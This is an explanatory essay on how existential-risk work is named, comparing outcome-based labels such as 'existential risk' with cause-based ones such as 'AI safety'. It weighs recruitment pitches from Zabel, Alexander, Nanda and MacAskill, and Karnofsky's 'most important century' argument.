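# Naming existential risk: broad framings and cause-specific labels

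## What the labels mean and what is in dispute

A small number of researchers, charities and officials work on dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or end it, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence and asteroid impacts. They have never agreed on a name for this work. Some use a broad label that covers many dangers, such as "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Others prefer a label for one source of danger, such as "AI safety" or "biosecurity". Much of the argument over names took place within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Many people in the movement who worry about these dangers hold to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the academic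 field, Beard and Torres (2024) date its emergence as a unified subject to the early 2000s and report that it has been called "Existential Risk Studies", "Existential Risk Research" and "Existential Risk Mitigation".

Claire Zabel led a team at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, that funded efforts to bring people into longtermist work. In a memo written for a retreat in July 2022 and published in 2023, she argued that recruiters whose main concern was existential risk should talk less about effective altruism and longtermism. She wanted them to talk more about existential risk itself, the arrival of transformative technology (technology able to change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did), and "the most important century", Holden Karnofsky's hypothesis that this century could shape humanity's future more than any other, mainly through advanced AI.

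One of the counterarguments Zabel recorded was that her replacement "isn't a very natural frame either", and that recruiters should name the causes and bring people straight into work on AI or on biological risk. She agreed that recruiters should do some of this too, but suspected that a broader label would still help to introduce background concepts, such as the difference between an existential risk and a global catastrophic one.

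The exchange is a few lines long, and nobody in it explains what would make a frame natural. The participants also treat several labels as competing alternatives even though the labels have rather different purposes, so readers need to distinguish them before judging whose argument was stronger.

### The basic terms

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the term "existential risk" in its present sense. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, which can be a single person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. A danger's intensity is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways of coping, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen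 car, for example, is a personal and endurable danger, while genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom used "existential risk" for dangers that are both global and terminal, in which the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The words after "or" extend the definition to catastrophes that humanity survives in a permanently reduced state. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a lifetime prison sentence, which he counts as a terminal outcome for the prisoner even though the prisoner is still alive. The definition excludes many dreadful events because humanity could eventually recover from them. For example, Bostrom calls a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade extremely horrible, but classifies both as endurable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book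 *Calamity Theory*, objects that he sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high".

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, later shortened the definition. According to a review of his book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Ord (2020) describes three forms it could take. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves one without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value.

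Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. The destruction of humanity's potential need not be complete, but very little of that potential can remain. Convergence Analysis would make this explicit by putting "the vast majority" of humanity's potential in the definition. An existential catastrophe also need not look like a catastrophe when it happens. Ord compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may lock in a terrible outcome later. Philosophers still disagree about the wording. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to speak of lost potential at all or of lost expected value (the value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities).

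Extinction risk, the risk that no humans survive, is one part of existential risk, though people often say "existential" when they mean only extinction. People also confuse a risk, which is the chance of an event, with a catastrophe, which is the event itself. Convergence Analysis found specialists making this mistake. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who modelled pandemics that might arise from laboratory research, gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Later reviewers could not be sure whether that meant one pandemic in ten thousand would cause extinction or one in ten thousand would carry some risk of it. They chose the first reading only because the second made no sense.

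"Global catastrophic risk" is the looser term. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of chapters by specialists, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use it for any risk that could "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and say that it has no sharp definition. They would include an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region of the world escapes it, but not an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage. They leave open where the threshold lies between those points. Other writers have set it far higher, at the death of a tenth or a quarter of the world's population. By the 10 million marker, global catastrophes are a regular part of history, though no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the Black Death, the Spanish flu, the Taiping Rebellion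 and both world wars.

| Outcome | Extinction risk? | Existential risk? | Global catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unrecoverable collapse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unrecoverable dystopia | No | Yes | Usually; disputed if it arrives without mass death or economic loss |
| Recoverable catastrophe, such as a pandemic that kills 10 million | No | No | Yes |

The one hedged cell reflects a disagreement over whether all existential risks are also global catastrophic risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat them as an especially severe subset. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post on how these terms overlap, argues that some existential catastrophes are not global ones. Its main example is what Ord calls a desired dystopia, such as a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion with the approval of most people living in it.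 The post counts this as existential but not global because it need not cause deaths or economic damage. That argument works only if the death and damage figures define a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic offer them as markers for a definition about well-being, name worldwide tyranny as a candidate, and include in their diagram harms that permanently and drastically reduce quality of life. By their definition, the subset claim mostly holds. The difficult case is a dystopia whose inhabitants are comfortable and whose only fault is that it prevents a better future.

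A related term, "risk factor", is often used for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. A war between great powers could be one. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, described risk factors as things that will not cause humanity's demise but could make people much more susceptible to things that would.

### Four ways of grouping dangers

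The labels in this debate group dangers by outcome, cause, period, or the moral view that makes them matter.

"Existential risk", "extinction risk" and "global catastrophic risk" all group risks by outcome. So does "suffering risk" or "s-risk", which covers events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. A group defined by outcome can include causes of any kind. After the grid, Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks a second time, again by outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops beyond its present form. In a "shriek", it does develop, but only into a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a slow and irreversible loss of the things we value. The bangs alone include nuclear war, an engineered virus, a badly programmed superintelligence, an asteroid,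 self-replicating nanotechnology, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off.

"AI safety", "biosecurity", "pandemic preparedness" and "nuclear risk" group risks by cause. This may be the most solid of the four principles in daily work, but the lines between causes are partly a matter of choice. Bostrom and Cirkovic divided their book into risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences and risks from hostile acts, a division they admitted was for convenience and often fairly arbitrary. An earthquake is natural, but how many people it kills depends on where and how people build their houses. Wind, temperature and rain affect how many people the blast and fallout from a nuclear bomb kill, even though the bomb is artificial. Famine once came mostly from drought and now comes mostly from wars, market failures and social breakdown, so the category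 it belongs in has changed over time.

"Transformative technology" is also a cause-specific label, though a broader one. It names a kind of source and excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes. Unusually, it defines that source by the size of its effects, including good ones. "Transformative AI" does the same for a single technology.

"The most important century" and Ord's title, *The Precipice*, both refer to periods. Ord uses "the Precipice" for a stretch of history that began with the detonation of the first atomic bomb in 1945, and his introduction describes the next few centuries as a test for humanity. Bostrom had drawn a similar line in 2002, when he wrote that there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from impacts from space. Karnofsky's period is a single century and Ord's may run to several, and someone could accept either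 without accepting the other. Because a period label covers everything that happens in that time, it includes the chance of a very good future along with the dangers.

"Longtermism" and "effective altruism" name moral outlooks rather than dangers. Zabel worried mainly that, as recruiting labels, they lose capable people who find the outlook too utilitarian or too philosophical but might still work on the dangers. Her lesser concern was transparency. Effective altruists also work on global poverty and farm animals, so a newcomer who hears the name may not guess that a recruiter has AI or pandemics in mind.

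The four principles are not fully independent, because a definition by outcome can depend on a moral view. Bostrom's later wording, from 2012, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, which requires a judgement about what is desirable. The *Venn diagrams* post concedes that whether a scenario counts as existential depends on one's moral theory. Even bangs involve a value judgement. Bostrom notes that his definition assumes it is not worse to be alive, and that if non-existence were better, the end of humanity would be no disaster. Beard and Torres find the same link in the history of the field, which they divide into three waves of research by their definitions, motivating values, systems of classification and methods. The first grew out of transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people beyond their present biological limits. The second grew out of longtermism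 and effective altruism. The most recent studies global systems and takes less interest in ethics. Beard and Torres add that individual scholars have moved between the waves without feeling that their views had changed much, so the waves are a pattern in the literature more than a set of rival camps. Still, "existential risk" draws on a philosophical tradition that "extinction risk" mostly does not need, since whether humans survive does not depend on what counts as a good future.

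The argument over Zabel's memo is about the kind of label as well as its breadth. She wanted to shift some of the emphasis in recruiting from two moral views to a mixture of an outcome (existential risk), a broad cause (transformative technology) and a period (the most important century). She wanted to keep the older terms and thought recruiting through effective altruism should stay strong. Her critic wanted to replace this mixture with more specific causes. Someone could dislike the mixture too and still keep one broad label, provided it grouped dangers by a single principle.

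### Three senses of "natural"

A category can be natural because its members share causes or remedies. Bostrom and Cirkovic asked in their opening pages whether their book was as ill-conceived as a volume on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They answered that the dangers are linked. An asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate, so a store of food would be useful after any of them. Much of the harm from a pandemic or a nuclear attack by terrorists would come from the breakdown of social order that followed. These links are real but patchy, since soot connects only three dangers on a long list and is irrelevant to others, such as a badly programmed AI.

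A category can also be natural because its definition is clear enough for people to agree on what falls inside it. "Extinction risk" does very well by this standard. "Existential risk" has clear central cases but unclear borderline ones, because Ord declines to fix how much of humanity's potential must be lost. "Global catastrophic risk" does badly because it was deliberately defined without a precise cut-off, which was considered unnecessary at that stage.

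A category can also be natural because an audience understands it without explanation. Most people already have a fair idea of what nuclear war is. "The most important century" means little without a long argument, and listeners may think they understand "existential risk" but take it to mean only extinction. These are guesses that only tests on actual audiences could confirm.

A label may pass one of these tests and fail another. "Extinction risk" is clear, but it covers both asteroids and engineered viruses, which have different causes and call for different defences. "Nuclear risk" is familiar, and nuclear weapons share a technology and a set of treaties, but the label is loosely defined and can mean a leaking reactor, one stolen bomb or a war between superpowers. "Transformative AI" names a single technology, but outsiders will not know the phrase, and specialists may disagree over whether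 a given system has changed society as much as farming did.

This leaves the exchange in Zabel's memo less settled than it looks. If the critic meant that AI and pandemics have too little in common to form one field of work, her reply doesn't answer the objection, because it concerns teaching. If the critic meant that newcomers don't understand the broad labels, her reply comes close to conceding the point, because newcomers have yet to learn the meaning of a label that is used to introduce background concepts. She defends the broad labels as a way to teach those concepts, so their value depends on who needs to learn them. A biologist who joins a team that screens orders for synthetic DNA can do the job well without knowing how an existential risk differs from a global catastrophic one. A graduate choosing between that team and an AI laboratory needs some way to compare the two dangers, which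 neither "biosecurity" nor "AI safety" provides.

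## The case for leading with existential risk

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that effective altruists were putting the long term into all their branding. They had a Long-Term Future Fund and an FTX Future Fund, and the philosopher Will MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for longtermism. Alexander doubted that the word "longtermism" helped make people worry about AI. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. If such an AI's goals conflicted with human survival, it might kill any reader under about 50 and everyone they knew. Yet effective altruists often began by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. A listener who says no, or who gets bored, still has the same reason to fear AI.

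Alexander thought the same of pandemics and nuclear war. Most projects that longtermist funds supported in those fields aimed to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years, and people can want that without having a view about the distant future.

Alexander also claimed that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" rarely disagree about what to do. To find a disagreement, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only those people may be indifferent. A longtermist also counts everyone who would never be born, and so prefers to prevent the war. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty, and Alexander admitted that he had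 assumed certainty to make the numbers work. He granted that longtermists might also favour very slow work, such as a tiny rise in economic growth that compounds over centuries. But he rarely saw them do so, because most expected AI to determine humanity's future within a hundred years.

His advice was about conversations with non-philosophers, and he thought philosophers who really were longtermists should say so. The newsletter Future Matters summarised his worry as being that "longtermism" might be a worse brand than "existential risk", even if it was not a worse philosophy. He argued that the risk label would prompt listeners to raise the most useful objection, which is to ask whether the danger is really so high.

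The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022), in *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*, imagined someone working on bed nets against malaria who discovers a new parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. The discoverer must convince others that the parasite is real, but the outlook that led them to study bed nets doesn't matter. Yglesias thought the same of AI. He considered whether it will cause extinction within 20 to 40 years a very controversial question of fact, but thought almost everyone would agree that, if it will, people should try to prevent it.

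### How soon is "soon"?

The pitch depends on the danger being close, and the evidence for that had already strengthened by the end of 2022. Cotra's 2020 report estimated that transformative AI would arrive around 2050, and Yglesias reported two years later that she had moved her median to 2040. When Zabel published her memo in 2023, she added a note that progress in AI had become a stronger reason for her proposal than any other she listed. AI has continued to advance quickly since then, and 2031 is now about five years away, compared with nine when Alexander wrote. It is now easier than in 2022 to argue that transformative AI will arrive within most listeners' lifetimes.

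The other half of the premise is that this AI might kill people. An early date supports that only indirectly, by leaving less time to make the technology safe. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be harmless has no reason to change their mind on learning that it is coming sooner.

### Counting the people alive now

In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, Neel Nanda (2022) argues that a recruiter can make the case for working on existential risk by defending either the claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime or the claim that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. He wants introductory material to drop the moral philosophy, because each further claim is another chance to lose the listener. Nanda works on AI safety but doesn't really identify as a longtermist. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, which tells people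 to maximise the sum of well-being, and cares more about people alive today than about those in the distant future. He thinks these disagreements with other effective altruists make almost no difference to what he should do.

About 8 billion people are alive. A 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance to 8 million. These figures are averages over possible outcomes. Out of a hundred separate 1% gambles, on average one would kill everyone and the rest would kill no one.

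These totals are easier to judge as yearly rates. A commenter under Alexander's post who taught introductory courses on effective altruism made this conversion for students and compared the results with malaria, which by the commenter's figures kills roughly 400,000 people a year. Spread over 50 years, Nanda's threshold for AI comes to 1.6 million expected deaths a year, about four times the toll of malaria. His threshold for biology comes to 160,000, less than half the toll of malaria. That is a serious danger, but anyone who counts only present lives could reasonably put malaria first. The commenter thought much the same about a 0.1% risk over a century. So the two thresholds are less interchangeable than Nanda suggests, and his argument depends mostly on the one for AI.

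Expected deaths also measure only the size of a danger, not how much anyone can do about it. A research programme that lowered the risk from AI from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, but the threshold gives a newcomer no reason to think that joining such a programme would have that effect. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related objection, that existential risk comes out as the top priority only if people count future generations. Yglesias replied that the whole idea of prioritising was "a little bit fake". He could write the occasional column on AI and still give a tenth of his subscription revenue to global health, because his twentieth column on AI would achieve very little. That is a good answer for a columnist but a poor one for the people recruiters want, who have one career each and cannot devote it to both AI and malaria.

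Much therefore depends on the probability. Nanda's estimate for AI was 10–20%, far above his threshold, though he called both of his claims "really weird" and thought newcomers were right to be sceptical. A commenter under Alexander's post who had worked on these questions for years found the arguments for high numbers brittle. If the true figure for AI were one in a thousand over thirty years, a longtermist would still rank AI risk at or near the top of their priorities, but someone who discounted the future at 5% a year might not. Another commenter, who often talked to people new to effective altruism, found it much easier to get them to take the basic ideas of longtermism seriously than the idea that AI might kill them personally. A third noted that many people hear "1%" and treat it as zero. Alexander's approach replaces a dispute about ethics with one about facts, which may be harder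 to win. Its best defence is that anyone who goes on to work on AI risk will have to be convinced of the facts anyway.

### People whom the philosophy puts off

Zabel built on Alexander and Nanda, but she had in mind people whose reasons for helping would have little to do with effective altruism. In her version, listeners hear that they and the people they love might die, and everything they have worked for might be destroyed, because a small group is being reckless with technology. She thought this was closer to ordinary morality than either effective altruism or longtermism, and pointed out that many of the most popular stories are about saving the world. "Longtermism" also sounds like a concern with sustainability or the far future, which is misleading if the speaker is worried about the next few years.

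She asked her readers whether they would have chosen moral philosophy as the main way to recruit help if they had woken up in 2022 with no memory of how their movement had developed and been told that these dangers might be close. She doubted it, and suspected that they overrated the philosophical route because most of them had taken it themselves. She noted that people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the good in global health and animal welfare, and she expected such people to be useful against these dangers too. She also worried about people who join what looks like an accessible way to be a good person and then find a movement that is often preoccupied with elites. A label that named the danger would be less likely to disappoint them.

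The AI researcher Andrew Critch had made a similar choice when addressing other scientists. He used "existential safety" in the title of a research agenda, instead of the more obvious "AI safety", because he did not want readers to treat the danger as distant and put off dealing with it. He thought people could understand and support existential safety without joining a niche community. He backed Nanda's proposal on the condition that it did not encourage extreme actions in the name of preventing catastrophe.

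### Where the pitch and the definition part

Nanda's thresholds count only the deaths of people alive now, so they don't use the part of Bostrom's and Ord's definitions about long-term potential. The pitch would be just as strong if humanity had no long-term future to lose.

That leaves some existential risks out. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* gives the example of a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies but never spreads to other stars. This can count as an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, but "You and everyone you know might die" gives a listener no reason to worry about it. *Existential risk is badly named* separates extinction and collapse, which are bad according to many moral theories, from a future that levels off too early or turns out flawed, which is a disaster according to far fewer. The pitch has broad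 appeal because it covers only extinction and collapse.

A disaster can strike soon even if most of the loss it causes lies far in the future, but people on both sides of this argument also tend to treat "existential risk" as the near-term label and "longtermism" as the far-term one. A longtermist would be as keen as anyone to prevent an engineered pandemic in 2035, but would say that most of what it destroyed lay centuries later. "Existential risk" also refers to those later losses, so someone who wants to talk only about deaths in the near future would do better to say "extinction risk" than to use either term. *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?*, a forum post from August 2022, proposes this for public use. Its author had listened to the economist Tyler Cowen question MacAskill about whether judging acts by their consequences still makes sense for enormous populations,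 and whether it can explain the value of funding the arts. The author thought these doubts about longtermism would not have come up if MacAskill had only defended preventing extinction.

Alexander could answer that most people take "existential" to mean "extinction", so the label gives them the right idea. This is probably true, but it is an awkward defence of a label that Zabel recommended partly for its transparency, since listeners would agree to help because they had misunderstood the term.

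The pitch also extends beyond existential risk. If only present lives count, a pandemic that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, since it kills 7.92 billion people rather than 8 billion. Nanda accepts this and says he doesn't care much about the difference. For a longtermist the difference is enormous, because survivors might rebuild. Commenters under Alexander's post pointed out that bunkers and plans for rebuilding civilisation look much less worthwhile to someone who counts only present lives. The two outlooks therefore lead to different priorities within biosecurity, which counts against Alexander's claim that they seldom do.

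In one respect, though, an argument that counts present lives is more consistent than one that counts future lives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high levels of existential risk greatly reduce the value of efforts to lower it. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, surviving this one adds relatively little to its expected future, because another disaster will probably follow. A recruiter who opens by stressing how dangerous the world is may therefore weaken any later appeal to trillions of future people. Counting present lives avoids this problem, since removing a 2% risk saves twice as many expected lives as removing a 1% risk, whatever happens afterwards.

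### MacAskill's defence of longtermism

MacAskill replied to Alexander in the comments that he wanted people to promote both ideas and see which caught on, but he leaned towards longtermism. He was defending the claim that protecting future generations should be *a* key moral priority, which is weaker than the strong longtermist claim Alexander had quoted, that it should be *the* key priority. He thought it very hard to guess without testing which message would work, since small changes of wording can greatly change how people react ("future generations" and "the unborn" refer to the same people). He cited message tests in which longtermism seemed to do at least as well as existential risk.

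His deeper argument was that people should promote what they fundamentally care about, because the best means of achieving it may change. Telling people to eat less meat for their health may lead them to swap beef for chicken, so more animals suffer. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy. People who join to prevent extinction may not care about preventing a future where AI is under control but locks in bad values, which MacAskill considered a large part of what is at stake. If progress in AI slowed, these recruits might also drift away, and those who had raised the alarm would look foolish. Progress has not slowed so far, but he was speaking of a ten-year period that runs to 2032.

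MacAskill also feared that the pitch would create enthusiasts for faster AI. Some listeners will accept that AI is hugely powerful, decide that the danger is small, and conclude that it could give people alive today very long and happy lives. The case for speed is hard to resist if only present lives count. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could end death from disease and old age, removing a 1% risk of extinction would save 80 million expected lives, but a delay of little more than a year would lose as many. Someone who put the risk at 10–20%, as Nanda does, would accept a delay of well over a decade to remove it. The case for speed also depends on whether AI could realistically end these deaths. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejected that hope in a March 2026 post, denying in its title that superintelligence will "magically cure all diseases". A longtermist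 can reply more simply that a few years' delay matters little compared with the whole of the future.

Nanda's reply to MacAskill was mainly about recruitment. He argued that people have to accept the arguments about AI before they work on AI risk, and that starting with longtermism only adds a step. He thought very few people accept those arguments and then choose another problem because they don't care about future people. He feared that more people would hear AI risk presented as a matter of 10<sup>30</sup> future lives and conclude that it was not for them. He limited this argument to persuading people to change careers, and allowed that longtermism might be better for shifting the values of a whole society. He also granted that longtermism could lead people to AI work if they came for the philosophy and then made friends who worked on AI.

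Nanda has the stronger argument about recruitment, but he doesn't answer the point about means and ends. Zabel conceded part of that point in her memo. She could imagine effective altruists one day deciding that the welfare of digital minds mattered more than preventing misaligned AI, and finding that the two aims conflicted. Recruits who cared only about existential risk would then be less useful to them. She thought this possibility was worth watching but didn't outweigh the benefits.

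MacAskill added that most people who work on existential risk, himself included, think the large majority of it comes from AI, so the pitch is really about "AI risk". Many people dislike that idea and associate it with the technology industry or doomsday cults. In Nanda's figures, AI likewise accounts for about 91% of expected deaths at the two thresholds (80 million of 88 million). A broad label can keep AI out of the first sentence, but listeners who ask what the danger is will soon hear about AI.

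### Morale and recruits

A commenter under Alexander's post, who called himself a "psych professor" and was very probably Miller, objected that a frightening label may attract people and then wear them down. He agreed that existential risk grabs attention better than longtermism does, partly because people respond strongly to bad news and partly because films have made these dangers familiar. But he thought people who were already convinced risked burnout, fatalism and paralysis, and needed longtermism's hopeful picture of the future to keep going. He also had a hunch that many in the public would respond better to hope than to alarm. Some religious believers, for example, expect nearly all their existence to come after death, so a threat to their life on Earth may not frighten them much.

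He called the hunch an empirical question. He had suggested that Christians might welcome a larger future population because it would mean more souls to save, but someone who had grown up in a church replied that people there didn't think this way, and someone else said that "stewardship" would resonate better. The worry about burnout is more plausible. Nanda says that work on unlikely disasters can be depressing, and that he gets his motivation from intellectual satisfaction and the company of people who share his concerns. But burnout is a problem of retaining people, so a group could still recruit with existential risk and talk about good futures once people had joined.

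Zabel gave the most direct evidence against her own proposal. She knew of relatively few people working full-time on existential risk from AI or biology who had come in through the existential risk frame alone, though this had seemed more true to her in 2022 than in 2023. A surprisingly large share of the people doing this work had come through effective altruism.

These numbers are hard to interpret because recruiters had spent most of the previous decade talking about effective altruism. If nearly everyone hears one pitch, most recruits will come from it even if another would have worked better. A fair comparison would need the share of listeners who took up the work after each pitch, which Zabel didn't have. She asked for more experiments and a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years, which is about as much as her evidence could support.

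## The case for naming the technological transition or the century

Zabel also proposed two labels that do not mention a catastrophe, "transformative technology" and "the most important century". A recruiter who uses either one says that an enormous change is coming but leaves open whether it will be good. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, explained the reasoning behind both in *The "most important century" blog post series*.

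### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky begins with the distant future. Technology tends to give people more control over their surroundings, and with enough of it a civilisation could spread through the galaxy and last for a very long time. His main example is "digital people", conscious minds made of software that could live in virtual environments and run at different speeds. Rulers could use those environments to entrench absolute power over everyone inside them. The same technology could end disease and material poverty.

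Karnofsky then argues that this future could arrive quickly. For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas about how to produce food. In his illustration, eight ideas that each raise the food supply by half turn 8 units of food into 205, which support 205 people with 205 ideas. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do research would restore it, because extra resources would then buy more AI researchers. He calls such a system PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement.

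In a simple model, restoring the loop makes growth accelerate. If a fixed number of researchers raises output by a steady percentage each year, the economy always takes the same time to double. If the number of researchers grows in proportion to output, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first doubling takes 20 years, the next take 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and output in the model becomes infinite after 40 years. In reality, growth would reach physical limits first. Karnofsky claims that humanity could reach those limits within this century.

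Whether this happens so soon depends on when PASTA arrives. Karnofsky based his forecast partly on estimates of computing power. When he wrote, no AI model had been even 1% as big as a human brain, measured by the computations it performed. He expected developers to be able to afford to train brain-sized models many times over by the end of the century. A survey of AI researchers also suggested that something like PASTA was more likely than not by then. He conceded that AI forecasting was not an established field and had no expert consensus like the one on climate change.

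The argument also depends on the transition having lasting effects. A burst of invention would make this century eventful, but later centuries could still correct its mistakes. In his introduction to *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky therefore claims that the transition could produce "highly stable civilizations" that fill the galaxy for billions of years. If he is right, people alive today could influence something that their descendants could not undo. If future civilisations kept changing their values and institutions as past ones have, this century would have a much weaker claim to being the most important.

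In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky agrees that any claim to live at a special time deserves initial skepticism. But he argues that even if expansion into the galaxy begins 100,000 years from now, we still live in the tiny fraction of time in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to populated. This argument makes our era look special, but it does little to single out this century, because 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries. The case for this century therefore has to rest on the forecasts about AI.

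In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said there was a really good chance that this century is the most important one, or at least very high on the list. He was not sure that a chance of only 0.1% would imply much.

The label covers gains as well as dangers because Karnofsky thinks the outcome could be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between. This is its main advantage over an appeal to survival. Recruits who had followed his argument would know from the start that the century could go badly even if humanity survives, which eases MacAskill's worry about people who join only to prevent extinction.

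### What counts as transformative

In 2016, Karnofsky defined transformative AI by comparing it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer the term to "human-level AI" because AI might change society enormously without matching human abilities. But they found that people used the term in very different ways. Dafoe applied it to AI that could lead to radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power". Horowitz applied it to AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, a definition that leaves out the systems that worry many people most. Consultants and the White House said that AI was already transforming business.

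Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels to clear this up. Each level requires a practically irreversible change, one that no motivated group could reverse with the knowledge and resources it had. Narrowly transformative AI changes a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. (Abolishing electricity today would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life, because healthcare and trade depend on it.) Radically transformative AI changes most important aspects of life and also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did.

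*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, counted AI as transformative only if it transformed society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work.

| What the AI does | Karnofsky's definition | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's level | Survey definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently changes policing and privacy through surveillance | Not transformative | Narrowly transformative | Not transformative |
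| Spreads through the economy as electricity did | Not transformative | Transformative | Transformative only if it replaces humans in half of useful work |
| Changes life as much as the industrial revolution did | Transformative | Radically transformative | Usually transformative, but not if humans still do most of the work |

Open Philanthropy (2024) later described transformative AI as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. This brings back the comparison with human minds that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to avoid. The 2024 description would exclude a collection of specialised programs that sped up science enormously, though Karnofsky's 2016 definition would include them.

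Two people can agree that transformative AI is coming while one expects a change as big as electricity and the other expects one as big as the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's argument about the century depends on the larger change, because electricity altered almost everything about daily life without settling the future of civilisation.

### Which dangers belong

AI fits both labels easily. Engineered pandemics fit "transformative technology" less directly, as a product of biotechnology, which as a whole might transform human life through its medicines as well as its weapons. This is a better reason to include pandemics than the change to society from a pathogen that killed everyone. If that change were enough, any sufficiently deadly weapon would be transformative, and the label would just be another name for extinction risk. Pandemics also fit Karnofsky's argument, since AI that automated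 science would presumably speed up biology too.

Nuclear war fits poorly under a label that names the technological transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons as their example of the narrowest kind of transformation, well below the level of the industrial revolution. The weapons are also about eighty years old, so they are not part of a transition that is still to come. A label that names the century fits better, because a nuclear war in 2040 could disrupt everything else Karnofsky hopes people will do this century.

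Asteroid risk is not part of the case for calling our period unusually dangerous, because it does not come from technology and is no higher this century than in others. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, puts the annual risk of a collision, without any human action, at about one in a hundred million, or one in a million per century. Asteroid defence, however, is an achievement of our period. Astronomers have detected all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across, and engineers have several possible ways to deflect one, whereas nobody in 1600 knew of the danger.

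Labels for the transition or the century group things by technology or period rather than by harm, so they also include things that are not dangers. "Transformative AI" covers a project to spread the benefits of AI to poor countries, as well as research on how to treat digital people well. "Existential risk" excludes the first of these but includes asteroid impacts. Grouping by technology or period suits an organisation that wants to influence the whole transition, but the labels would be almost useless to an official who has to list national emergencies.

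### Is this really the most important century?

MacAskill doubts that people today are among the most influential who will ever live. He defines influence as how much expected good someone can do by spending a given amount of resources now rather than investing them for later. This depends on what people know as well as on events. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future but had no way of knowing it would have lived at a pivotal time without being influential in this sense.

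MacAskill's first objection is that the hypothesis that this century is decisive starts with a very low probability. If humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. Even if there are only a hundred trillion of them, the chance of being among the million most influential people is one in a hundred million before looking at any evidence. To raise that to one in ten, the evidence would have to favour the hypothesis by a factor of about 10 million. He notes that a medical trial with a result just significant at the usual 5% level might supply a factor of about three. The case for a decisive century rests on informal arguments, and he does not see how these could be millions of times stronger than the evidence from a good trial.

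MacAskill also argues that people who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect their own reasoning, just as a player who deals a deck in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Present events are vivid, and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. He quotes Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

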